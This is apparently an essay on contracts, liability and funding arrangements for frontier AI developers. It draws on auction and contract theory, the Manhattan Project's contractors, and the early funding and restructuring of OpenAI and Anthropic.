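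A less drastic remedy is a minimum price. In *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns*, Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2022) propose an auction in which nobody may bid below a published floor, and the buyer draws lots if several suppliers bid the floor price. Low-cost suppliers can still win, but they can't undercut others who bid the floor. In the paper's example, suppliers' costs range from 0 to 1, and suppliers with higher costs provide better quality. An ordinary auction and a random choice both give the buyer an average gain of about 0.33, while a floor of 0.75 raises it to about 0.37. If quality is a serious enough concern, the best floor is so high that the buyer chooses entirely at random.

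Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Lopomo and colleagues cite research on Italian government contracts that compared auctions won by the lowest bidder with auctions that reject unusually low and high bids. Rejecting extreme bids made the choice of winner close to random, yet delays and cost overruns tended to be smaller. These contracts didn't involve AI, and delays are a limited measure of quality. But a buyer that can't tell careful developers from careless ones has good reason to set the price itself and choose a developer based on whatever it can verify.

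### A share of the returns

An AI project may also produce something valuable, such as a model that the developer can sell to other customers. The buyer and the developer then have to decide who gets the returns. A developer that gets a share has a reason to make the project succeed, even if the buyer can't see what it is doing.

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, explains why a simple percentage has an advantage over more complicated formulas. In his model, the buyer knows only some of the things the developer could do and doesn't know how likely the others are. The buyer wants the contract with the highest guaranteed average payoff, whatever the developer is able to do.

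Suppose the developer gets a third of the returns, and the buyer knows of one approach that would leave the developer with 400 on average after its costs. The developer would take a different approach only if that also left it with at least 400 on average. The buyer receives twice the developer's share, so it is guaranteed at least 800 on average. Carroll proves that no other type of contract guarantees the buyer more than the best simple percentage does.

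The best percentage depends on which approaches the buyer knows about. If the buyer knows of only one, which costs c and returns y on average, the developer's share should be √(c/y), which guarantees the buyer (√y − √c)². For an approach that costs £25m and returns £100m, the developer should get half, and the buyer can count on £25m.

A bonus for reaching a target can be much worse for the buyer than a share of returns. Suppose the developer instead receives £50m if returns reach £60m, and nothing otherwise. The approach the buyer knows about would still leave the developer with £25m. But the developer may also know of a gamble that costs nothing, has a slightly better than even chance of returning exactly £60m, and otherwise returns nothing. The developer would prefer the gamble, which would leave the buyer with only about £5m on average. With a half share, the gamble would be worth only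 about £15m to the developer, so it would choose the approach the buyer knows about.

*Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the buyer can improve the guarantee by drawing the percentage at random before offering the contract. The improvement can be very large, and the developer still sees only a simple percentage. A public buyer might struggle to explain to its auditors why it set a contractor's pay at random.

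Carroll assumes that the worst possible result is a return of zero. That is reasonable for an investor in an ordinary project, but an AI system can also harm people outside the contract.

A validation run checks that the system works as intended before anyone relies on it. Skipping it saves the developer £10m but carries a 5 percent chance of destroying £1bn of project returns. That is an average loss of £50m, so the run is worth doing for the project as a whole. But a developer with a 10 percent share of returns bears only £5m of that average loss, so it skips the run to save £10m. Its share must be above 20 percent for it to gain from doing the run.

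A smaller share is enough if the buyer helps pay for the run. If the buyer reimburses 80 percent of the cost, the developer saves only £2m by skipping the run, and any share above 4 percent deters it from doing so. The share needed also depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. If the developer believes the chance of failure is 1 percent instead of 5, it would need a share above 100 percent to consider an unreimbursed run worthwhile, which is impossible.

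The other precaution is a check that criminals can't misuse the model. Skipping it brings the release forward and adds £40m to returns, but carries a 1 percent chance of £20bn of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is £200m, five times the gain. None of that harm reduces the returns, so any share of them rewards the developer for skipping the check. A developer with a 10 percent share gains £4m by skipping it, so a penalty that applies only if the harm occurs has to exceed £400m to deter the developer.

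| Developer's share | Does it do the validation run? | Penalty needed to make it do the misuse check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | Above £200m |
| 10% | No | Above £400m |
| 25% | Yes | Above £1bn |
| 50% | Yes | Above £2bn |

Giving the developer a larger share of the project's returns protects those returns but increases the developer's temptation to put outsiders at risk. Raising the share from 10 to 25 percent gets the developer to do the validation run, but the penalty for harming outsiders then has to be two and a half times as large.

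These penalties are just large enough to protect this one precaution, and the buyer rarely knows which precautions a developer might skip. If skipping the misuse check added £150m to returns, only a penalty above £1.5bn would deter a developer with a 10 percent share. A more general solution is to set the penalty at the same fraction of the harm as the developer's share of the returns. For a 10 percent share and £20bn of harm, the penalty is £2bn. The developer would then skip a precaution only when the extra returns exceed the average harm to outsiders.

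A commercial buyer has little reason to write such a penalty into the contract. If it keeps the other 90 percent of the returns, it gains £36m when the developer skips the misuse check. The law would then have to impose the penalty.

### When the developer cannot pay

A penalty deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and firms that can't fully pay for the harm they cause. A developer with £150m in assets can lose at most £150m, so raising the legal penalty from £400m to £4bn would not increase its loss. At a 1 percent chance of harm, its average loss is £1.5m, which is less than the £4m it gains from skipping the misuse check with a 10 percent share of returns.

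A later paper, *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, discusses cases in which firms that can't pay for all the harm they cause are too careful. This can happen because a firm would lose the money it spends on precautions anyway if an accident occurred, so precautions effectively cost it less. But if the chance of an accident is 1 percent, the discount is only about 1 percent, so too little care is much more likely for rare catastrophes.

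How much care a firm takes also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it was careless. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that negligence produces more care when care takes effort, as Shavell assumed, but strict liability produces more when care costs money. AI safety work mostly costs money, for computing time, salaries and delayed sales, so this is an argument for strict liability.

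The simplest way to deal with a developer that can't pay is to demand the money in advance, for example as a £400m bond that it loses if the harm occurs. A new organisation probably couldn't raise that much, however careful it was. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) warns that asset requirements can keep out firms that ought to take part but have little money. Even a developer that can raise the money will pass on the cost. If borrowing costs it 3 percentage points more than the bond earns, a £400m bond adds £12m a year to the price.

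Compulsory insurance is easier for a small developer to afford. If the insurer can see whether the developer does the misuse check, it would charge about £200m more for full cover when the check is skipped, which would make skipping it pointless. But if the insurer can't see this, the premium is the same either way and the insurer pays for the harm, so the developer has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. Shavell likewise finds that compulsory insurance tends to strengthen the motive for care when insurers can observe that care, and to weaken the motive when they can't.

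In a separate article on regulating insurance, Shavell considers the opposite policy, a ban on liability cover, which at least leaves the firm's own assets at risk. Insurers have few past losses from frontier AI on which to base a premium, and they may be unwilling to cover £20bn. They would need much the same access to the developer's work as a careful buyer would.

Paying in stages gives a developer something to lose even if it has no assets. A buyer could hold back part of the price until independent testers have approved the system, or until two years after delivery. This works like a bond that the buyer funds, but the amount held back can't exceed the contract's value, and few contracts are worth £400m. Paying in stages also brings back the problem of measurement, because if each payment depends on passing a test, the developer will concentrate on the test.

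Step-in rights let the buyer take over the work, including the code and the model's weights, if the developer breaks certain terms. They don't depend on the developer's wealth, and they can stop a dangerous project before it causes harm. But because the buyer hired the developer to do work it couldn't do itself, it may have to hand the project to a rival or shut it down. Neither will help if someone has already stolen the weights.

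The law could also make the buyer pay the penalty. The economist Guillaume Pommey finds that when the party doing the work may be unable to pay a penalty, the best rule is to place the whole penalty on the party that hired it. The buyer would then have a strong reason to choose a careful developer and check its work. How well this works depends on the buyer's ability to pay the penalty and monitor the developer. If the buyer is a government, taxpayers fund the penalty, and they are largely the same people who suffered the harm.

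### Sharing gains between rivals

Developers could agree to share returns with one another, not only with the buyer, so that losing a race would cost them less. The usual starting point for this argument is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by being less careful. If the winner chose safety s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e of what it would have got by succeeding itself, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and finds losing as bad as a disaster when e =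 1.

Suppose everyone knows each team's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the second team must reduce its safety to just under s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. This is worthwhile if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which is what it would get by letting the leader win. The highest safety at which the leader can avoid being overtaken is therefore

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

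With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent.

Sharing returns is one way to reduce enmity. If two teams care only about money and agree that the loser will get a third of the returns, the loser receives half as much as the winner, so enmity (e) is 0.5. But a small share does little. If the loser gets 10 percent, the chance of disaster only falls from 70 to about 66 percent. Eliminating the risk would require giving the loser about 41 percent.

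Sharing returns becomes harder with more teams, because nobody knows in advance who will come second. With five teams, the same protection would require each of the four losers to get 70 percent as much as the winner, leaving the winner with about a quarter of the total. Investors in a leading developer would probably not accept this. Competition law may also prevent rivals from pooling their profits.

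Some of the model's assumptions are too favourable to sharing. Capability in the model depends on luck, so a team that expects 41 percent for losing works just as hard as before. A real developer might cut back its research and rely on its share of the other teams' returns. This would slow the race, but it might leave the buyer without a working system. The model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team. If most of the harm falls on outsiders, as in the misuse check, a developer has less reason to be careful no matter how the teams divide the returns.

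Enmity can have causes besides money. A developer may believe that its rival would use a powerful AI badly, and a government may fear that a hostile state will build one first. No share of the profits would compensate for either outcome. A winner whose AI gave it great power might also refuse to pay, and the losers might be unable to force it to.

The model is more convincing about teams that are behind, because participants who were behind in the laboratory race described earlier were also more inclined to take the unsafe option. A buyer who hires two developers to attempt the same job could therefore promise each a substantial share of the returns, whichever one succeeds. The weaker developer would then have less reason to cut corners to catch up, but this wouldn't slow a third developer that the buyer hadn't hired.

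## The Manhattan Project's contractors

The US Army gave dangerous work on the Manhattan Project, its programme to build an atomic bomb, to people and organisations it had reasons to doubt. General Leslie Groves took charge of the project in September 1942. Within ten months he had engaged a reluctant chemical company, a university that didn't know what the work was, and a laboratory director whom security officers had refused to clear.

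### Clearing Oppenheimer

J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, was already leading a small group on the physics of the bomb. Groves needed someone to run a new laboratory, later built at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that would design the weapon. Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind* (2025), an extract from Groves's memoir *Now It Can Be Told*, shows that Groves doubted Oppenheimer's capability as well as his loyalty. Oppenheimer had almost no administrative experience and no Nobel Prize, while the heads of the project's three main laboratories all had one. Nobody Groves consulted was enthusiastic about him. The only physicist Groves felt sure of was Ernest Lawrence, who was leading work on one method of separating uranium that Groves believed would collapse without him.

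The security officers objected to Oppenheimer's associations. His wife and his brother had both belonged to the Communist Party, and he had given money to causes the party supported. The officers doubted his aims and feared he might pass what he learned to the Soviet Union.

Groves read the original reports on Oppenheimer and ignored the security officers' conclusions. He later testified that much of the project's work would have meant nothing to a security officer, according to Atomic Archive's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. On July 20, 1943, he ordered Oppenheimer's clearance "irrespective of the information which you have concerning Mr. Oppenheimer". He explains in his memoir that he felt Oppenheimer's potential value outweighed any security risk.

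This order came late. Groves and Conant had already addressed Oppenheimer as scientific director in February (*Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer*, 1943). By July he knew as much about the bomb as anyone, so if he had been refused clearance, the project would have lost its director and he would still have known its secrets. Groves might have cleared him anyway, but a buyer who lets a candidate start before the check is finished has already mostly decided to accept them.

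Groves also had some power over the people who did the vetting. A history of American counterintelligence on the Federation of American Scientists' website describes a wartime security group whose head reported directly to him. The officers' refusal shows that they were willing to give him unwelcome advice, but Groves, who needed Oppenheimer most, could overrule them. Oppenheimer was not the only exception. Minutes from August 1943, which the National Security Archive has published, record a system of "vouching" at Los Alamos for the many essential people whom the project could not properly clear.

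Groves's gamble on Oppenheimer succeeded. Los Alamos tested a working bomb in July 1945, and historians have found no convincing evidence that Oppenheimer spied. But he wasn't entirely candid. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* recounts that he waited until August 1943, after Groves had cleared him, to report that an intermediary had approached scientists on behalf of the Soviet Union. He also invented part of the story to protect a friend.

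The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the project after the war, suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953. It revoked the clearance in 1954 after a four-week closed hearing, according to the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*. Groves testified that, as he read the law then in force, he would not clear Oppenheimer. The law required the commission to find that a person's access to secrets would "not endanger the common defense or security". Groves took this to exclude anyone who might be a danger, whether the chance was 5 or 10 percent, however useful the person was.

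He could hold this view without having changed his mind about Oppenheimer. In 1943 he weighed the value of success against the risk, as the break-even calculation for developers A and B did, but the law as he read it limited the risk regardless of the value. Developer A, with its 5 percent chance of a breach, would fail that test even if success were worth a thousand times the loss from a breach. A fixed limit is harder for an official in a hurry to argue his way around, but it can exclude the only person able to do the work.

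In December 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the 1954 decision because the commission had broken its own rules in reaching it. She objected mainly that the hearing was unfair, so the annulment doesn't settle whether Groves took a reasonable risk in 1943.

### Du Pont and the one-dollar fee

Most of the doubts about Du Pont's role were Du Pont's own. The project needed plutonium, which nuclear reactors (then called piles) produce from uranium, but in the autumn of 1942 nobody had yet built a working reactor.

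The Army originally chose the engineering firm Stone and Webster as its main contractor. Smyth explains in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of the project, that by October 1942 the work had become too complicated and spread out for one company. Groves decided that only Du Pont could handle all phases of the plutonium work. He recalls in Isegoria's *It had taken them many years to get nylon into mass production* (2025), another extract from his memoir, that the physicist Arthur Compton agreed at once but warned him to expect strong opposition.

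Groves could at least check Du Pont's record as a builder. The Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, part of an official history of the project, describes a firm that designed and built its own factories. During the First World War, it built an explosives plant in Tennessee that could make 900,000 pounds of smokeless powder a day, and a town for 30,000 workers. Neither Du Pont nor any other company had evidence that it could build a reactor.

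Du Pont hesitated because it was short of engineers and the chain reaction was far outside its experience. A team from the company spent a week reviewing the research at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which was designing the reactor. On November 10, Du Pont's executives told Groves that they had found no assurance of success. Even on favourable assumptions, they thought regular production in 1945 was possible but unlikely.

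Groves was encouraged that the executives hadn't refused. He was also getting a franker estimate than a buyer usually gets, since a company that wants a contract has a reason to exaggerate its chances of success. But the executives would have preferred to stay out, so they may have made the job sound harder than they believed it was.

Groves told Du Pont's leaders that President Roosevelt considered the project vital and that it could affect the outcome of the war. Crawford Greenewalt, who ran Du Pont's liaison with the Chicago scientists and later became its president, recalled that it then became "a question of patriotic duty", according to the Nuclear Museum. Groves issued a letter of intent on December 1, 1942, one day before the Chicago scientists achieved the first controlled chain reaction. A cost-plus contract later replaced the letter, and its main terms each affected Du Pont's incentives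 differently.

The government reimbursed everything Du Pont spent, so an extra safeguard cost the company nothing. The Chicago design for the reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, had about 1,500 tubes for uranium fuel. Du Pont's engineers added roughly 500 more as a margin, although some of the scientists thought this wasteful. In September 1944 the first reactor shut down because a by-product of the reaction was absorbing neutrons, and filling the extra tubes got it running properly. But reimbursement also gave Du Pont no reason to avoid real waste.

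Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" for its profits in the First World War, and its leaders refused to make a profit this time. In Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*, Groves says the contract included a one-dollar fee for purely legal reasons. By his account, the government paid the dollar soon after Japan's surrender, and its auditors then asked for 33 cents back because the contract hadn't run its full term. Time's *How to Make a Buck* dates the payment to 1950.

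Du Pont's fee was one dollar, so it gained nothing by prolonging the work or exaggerating its results. The fee also gave it no reason to stay, and the project tied up engineers it wanted for its own business. In September 1945 Du Pont asked Groves to find a replacement. The secretary of war pleaded with the company's president to continue, but he politely declined. Leaving was not a breach of trust, because Du Pont had said from the start that it would go after the war, but the government still had to find someone else to run Hanford.

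All patent rights went to the government. *MDH B1V13 General Patents*, a volume of the Army's history of the project, shows that this was general policy, not a special demand on Du Pont. The company therefore had no share of the returns and no reason to favour designs it could sell later. When Du Pont left, the government kept the plant and the rights, and General Electric took over running Hanford.

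**Liability.** The government protected Du Pont, which worked for a fee of one dollar, against any losses or legal claims. Without that protection, the contract would have put the whole company at risk. A wartime report in the National Security Archive's collection recommended that the government pay any settlement or court judgment arising from the contractor's work. Groves and his colleagues were thinking of the women who painted watch dials with radium around the time of the First World War, some of whom fell ill years later. Hanford workers might also fall ill long after the contract had ended.

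This kind of protection removes a financial reason to be careful, much as insurance does when the insurer can't see what the firm is doing. In this case, though, the government could see a good deal of what Du Pont was doing. B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* (1943) records that Du Pont recommended the equipment, the University of Chicago agreed to it and the government accepted it. The memorandum also raises the possibility of a catastrophic accident. The government would have to pay for one, so it had a strong reason to examine the design. Pommey's rule of penalising the party that hired the contractor is meant to have the same effect.

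Du Pont also insisted on complete control of the plutonium work, with the Chicago laboratory subordinate to it. Groves and Compton welcomed this because it saved them from having to coordinate university researchers and a large company. Du Pont's relations with the scientists were tense at first but improved.

In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Du Pont to build a new set of reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. The company again wanted full responsibility, plus a letter from President Truman confirming that the project mattered to national security. It accepted another one-dollar fee and ran the site until 1989. Its decades of work without profit suggest that a supplier's willingness to serve can depend on things other than money, such as public approval and control over the work.

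### The University of California at Los Alamos

Los Alamos needed an organisation to hire its staff and buy its supplies. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, the University of California took this on in December 1942 at the urging of Oppenheimer and Lawrence, who were both on its faculty. The university knew it would be managing a laboratory, but not what the laboratory was for or even which state it was in.

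This was a particular problem for Robert Underhill, the university's finance officer, who had to insure the place. Restricted Data's *Insuring the Bomb* (2012) reproduces a list of hazards from 1944, probably for Los Alamos. The list included high explosives, toxic uranium compounds, and a classified item that was apparently radiation. Underhill thought the enterprise was dubious for a university and kept trying to protect the university's legal and financial interests.

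The Army largely avoided having to decide whether it trusted the university by telling it very little. The university's administrators didn't need to know more, because Oppenheimer directed the science and answered to Groves. Administrators who have never seen a bomb design can't leak it, but they also can't judge whether the work is safe or object to how the laboratory does it. A buyer who wants a contractor to catch mistakes has to tell it more than the Army told the university in 1942.

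Underhill helped sign a renewal of the arrangement in 1952, and the university remained the sole operator of Los Alamos until 2006.

### Klaus Fuchs and the British assurance

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who fled to Britain in 1933. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*, a catalogue entry for his file at MI5 (Britain's domestic security service), says he had been an anti-Nazi agitator and Communist in Germany.

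Rudolf Peierls, a physicist working on the British atomic project in Birmingham, wanted Klaus Fuchs as an assistant because most other good theorists already had important work. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes Peierls's recollection that there was "some difficulty about security clearance" and that officials at first told him not to say what the work was about. They eventually gave way. MI5 asked the local chief constable about Fuchs, and he replied that the police had nothing against Fuchs and that Peierls considered him trustworthy. Fuchs received his clearance in 1941, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), an article by British government historians.

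Fuchs went to the United States in 1943 with a group of British scientists and later worked at Los Alamos. British officials assured Groves that their security service had cleared everyone in the group, and he accepted this, but Fuchs was already spying. The National Archives' entry dates his offer to spy for the Soviet Union to 1942, though other accounts say 1941. If the later date is right, he wasn't yet a spy when the British first cleared him, and the assurance was out of date when Groves relied on it.

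The mistake lasted for years. In November 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission cleared Fuchs for another visit, 16 days after the British request. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* says the service investigated him again when he worked at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, and looked at the old allegations of communist activity, but found nothing incriminating. Codebreakers exposed him in 1949 by reading Soviet messages, and in March 1950 a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

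Groves wouldn't accept his own officers' conclusions about Oppenheimer without reading the evidence, but he accepted the British government's conclusion about Fuchs. Questioning it would have meant asking an ally for its files. The Army also had Oppenheimer followed and opened his mail because it knew about his past. Given the British assurance, the Army had no particular reason to watch Fuchs.

These two cases are weak evidence that buyers should do their own vetting. MI5 had Fuchs's file and still missed him, so Groves might have missed him too. American vetting also failed at Los Alamos, where the physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass passed secrets to the Soviet Union. And Fuchs was one of dozens of British scientists whom the Americans accepted on similar terms.

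Oppenheimer's case provides even less evidence about whether Groves's judgement was sound. Suppose that either 5 or 30 percent of people with his record would spy, and that the two figures seem equally plausible. Learning that one such person did not spy raises the probability of the lower figure only from 50 to 58 percent.

The Fuchs case does support asking what an outside assurance is based on and how old it is. Part of the British assurance came from Peierls, who needed an assistant, just as Oppenheimer's clearance came from a general who needed a director.

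### What differs for AI

The wartime government was the only customer for plutonium and owned the plants that made it. If Groves had rejected Du Pont, the company would have gone back to making nylon and explosives. By contrast, a frontier AI developer that loses a government contract can keep developing AI without it.

Another reason the government could replace Du Pont was that the reactors stayed where they were. An AI developer usually owns its model and controls the computers that run it, so a buyer that falls out with the developer may have nothing to hand to a successor. Taking ownership of the model, as the Army did with patents, would require the developer to give up what it sells to everyone else, and few would agree to that for Du Pont's fee of one dollar.

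A buyer also could not keep an AI developer as ignorant as the University of California was, because the developer has to understand the model to build it. Keeping a contractor ignorant might still work if its job is more limited, such as supplying electricity to a data centre.

Protection against liability would be much easier to copy, and a developer worried about lawsuits might well ask for it. But Groves could call on the Chicago scientists to examine Du Pont's designs, whereas much of the expertise in frontier AI is inside the companies a government would be trying to check. If the government promised to pay for a developer's accidents without finding independent experts to inspect the work, it would weaken the developer's reason to be careful and have little to replace it.

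## The first funders of OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy backed OpenAI in 2017 and got a seat on its board, but it had far less control over OpenAI than the Army had over Du Pont. OpenAI had started as a non-profit in 2015 and still did mostly technical research.

### Why Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years for OpenAI's general support. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility with one other director for overseeing its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but it recommended the grant because of the partnership.

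Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to one of the few organisations outside universities and government that were trying to build transformative AI and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best, and that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than a group that worked only on reducing risk. OpenAI's capability therefore counted in its favour, even though Open Philanthropy wasn't buying a system and didn't need OpenAI to succeed. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to OpenAI because it expected OpenAI to matter with or without the grant.

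Open Philanthropy judged trustworthiness mainly by aims, and it described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned". It had disagreed with their early emphasis on distributing AI widely. After reading OpenAI's newer publications, it no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though it expected some in future. It checked its view through visits, conversations with the leaders, and discussions with other organisations and its own technical advisers. There was no competition for the grant. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this grant in response.

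Two of those technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI. They also lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this on the grant page, where it also said that its view of OpenAI as a leading laboratory rested largely on its technical advisers' opinions.

That view proved correct, so the ties probably did no harm in judging capability. They are more of a problem in judging aims. A friend who works at a laboratory knows its leaders better than any outside reviewer could, but has more reason to think well of them. Peierls had a similar conflict of interest when he vouched for Klaus Fuchs.

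The $30 million grant was far larger than others in the field. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records an award that October of $3.75 million over three years to an AI safety group, an eighth as much. But $30 million was only 3 percent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, and some people thought it a low price for a board seat.

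Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued the opposite. If OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have been getting something else, which he thought was an endorsement from the main funder of AI safety work. He worried that people deciding a year later where to put their own resources would take the grant as a sign that OpenAI was good for safety.

One commenter objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it didn't need anyone's approval. Another pointed out that a $1 billion pledge is not the same as having the money, and that a $30 million grant might have made a real difference. Hoffman replied that it would be worse if the grant had made a difference, because it would have enlarged an organisation he believed was making AI more dangerous.

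His argument depends on that belief. A funder who thought OpenAI would grow anyway, and might grow more safely with a sympathetic director, could still make the grant while accepting that it worked partly as an endorsement.

### What a board seat is worth

A grant gives the funder no share in the recipient, so the board seat was the main thing Open Philanthropy got in return. Directors can read the budget, hear about a deal before anyone signs it and question the chief executive in person, which deals with some of the hidden action. But directors owe their duty to the organisation and usually have to keep its secrets, so they may be unable to tell the funder what they have learned.

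A single director also can't block a decision alone, because boards decide by majority. When Elon Musk left the board in 2018, OpenAI listed four remaining directors, including Karnofsky. By March 2019 there were eight, so Karnofsky's share of the vote had fallen from a quarter to an eighth in about a year. A funder who wants to keep its influence as a board grows could ask for a fixed fraction of the seats, or for a veto over a few named decisions, such as a change of legal structure.

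The seat gave Open Philanthropy influence only while Karnofsky held it. He later described it as an arrangement for a few years, and he left in 2021. Open Philanthropy had also planned an informal review each year and a fuller one at the end of the grant, when it would decide whether to renew. The prospect of renewal gave OpenAI a reason to listen, but the grant was worth only about $10 million a year. After Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI could easily do without it.

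Even a majority of directors may be unable to use their powers. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, after some directors questioned his leadership, according to The Decoder. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. Bret Taylor became chair of a rebuilt board. The directors who fired Altman already had enough votes, so another one would not have helped. They lost because OpenAI couldn't run without its staff, who could all find work elsewhere.

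### The profit cap

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its employees into a new company, OpenAI LP, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, and everything above the limit would go to the non-profit. For the first investors the limit was 100 times their investment.

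Up to the cap, investors were entitled to an ordinary proportional share of returns. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invests $10 million reaches the cap at $1 billion. If that investor's stake earned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get the other $2 billion.

OpenAI also put the non-profit's board in control of the company and had investors sign an agreement that OpenAI's charter came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake, and those directors couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay investors.

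OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected to set lower caps as the risk fell. According to Fortune (2019), Microsoft was not in the first round, and later investors were to have different caps. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would pass 600 times within ten years.

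Later investors wanted an end to the non-profit's control as well as a looser cap. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, OpenAI had reportedly given investors in its two most recent rounds the right to take back $26.6 billion if that control did not end by certain deadlines. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, and it did, in a revised form. OpenAI did remove the caps, which Altman wrote had made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate.

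### What replaced it

The restructuring of October 2025 turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company that has to pursue a stated public purpose as well as returns. Everyone who had a share in the old company now owns ordinary stock. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives these stakes at the time:

- The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, had 26 percent, worth about $130 billion.
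- Microsoft had roughly 27 percent, which Fortune (2025) valued at about $135 billion.
- Current and former employees and other investors had the remaining 47 percent.

OpenAI has raised more money since, which has probably diluted these stakes.

Whether the non-profit benefited from the change depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose the old caps entitled investors and employees to $300 billion in total. This figure is invented, because OpenAI never published the real one.

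| Total paid out to owners | Non-profit's part under the caps | Non-profit's part with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $400 billion | $100 billion | $104 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $780 billion |

With ordinary stock, the non-profit does better than under the profit cap if OpenAI is a moderate success, but much worse if OpenAI becomes enormously valuable. Yet OpenAI had introduced the cap with that second outcome in mind. In 2019 it expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees.

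The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, equivalent to about 17 percent a year. The warrant restores some of what the Foundation gave up, but OpenAI describes the extra shares only as "significant".

On paper the Foundation keeps full control, since it appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. But when the restructuring took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The two boards are therefore mostly the same people, who would have to overrule themselves. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. Only Altman and Adam D'Angelo remain from the board of March 2019.

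Microsoft and the attorneys general of California and Delaware clearly affected the final terms. OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general, and Taylor (2025) acknowledged in *Built to benefit everyone* that it made several changes as a result. In a second article, Fortune (2025) calls the negotiations with Microsoft the main obstacle to completing the restructuring. The final terms give Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032. Microsoft and the attorneys general had legal rights that OpenAI couldn't ignore, whereas Open Philanthropy's only formal right had ended when Karnofsky left the board.

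Musk tried to get similar leverage through the courts. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, more than Open Philanthropy did. In 2024 he sued, accusing its leaders of "stealing a charity". He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and an end to the 2025 restructuring, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. On May 18, 2026, a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The jury took less than two hours, and Musk promised to appeal, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

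The verdict leaves the 2025 structure in place without deciding whether OpenAI broke its promises as a charity. Musk was an awkward plaintiff, because he owned a competing AI company and had himself proposed taking control of OpenAI in 2018. But the time limit would have been a problem for any donor, because a claim for breach of charitable trust had to be brought within three years, and a donor who waits to see how a new structure works out can easily miss that deadline.

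### Who paid for Anthropic's start

The Amodeis left OpenAI in 2020 with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in January 2021. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype, led its first funding round that year, which raised $124 million. He had co-founded two organisations that study threats to human survival, and he knew Dario Amodei through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

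Tallinn saw the investment as a way to support a company that put safety first and did not expect it to be profitable, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*, which relays a CNBC report. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, also took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the $580 million second round in 2022. Singh notes in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* that other early investors also had links to effective altruism.

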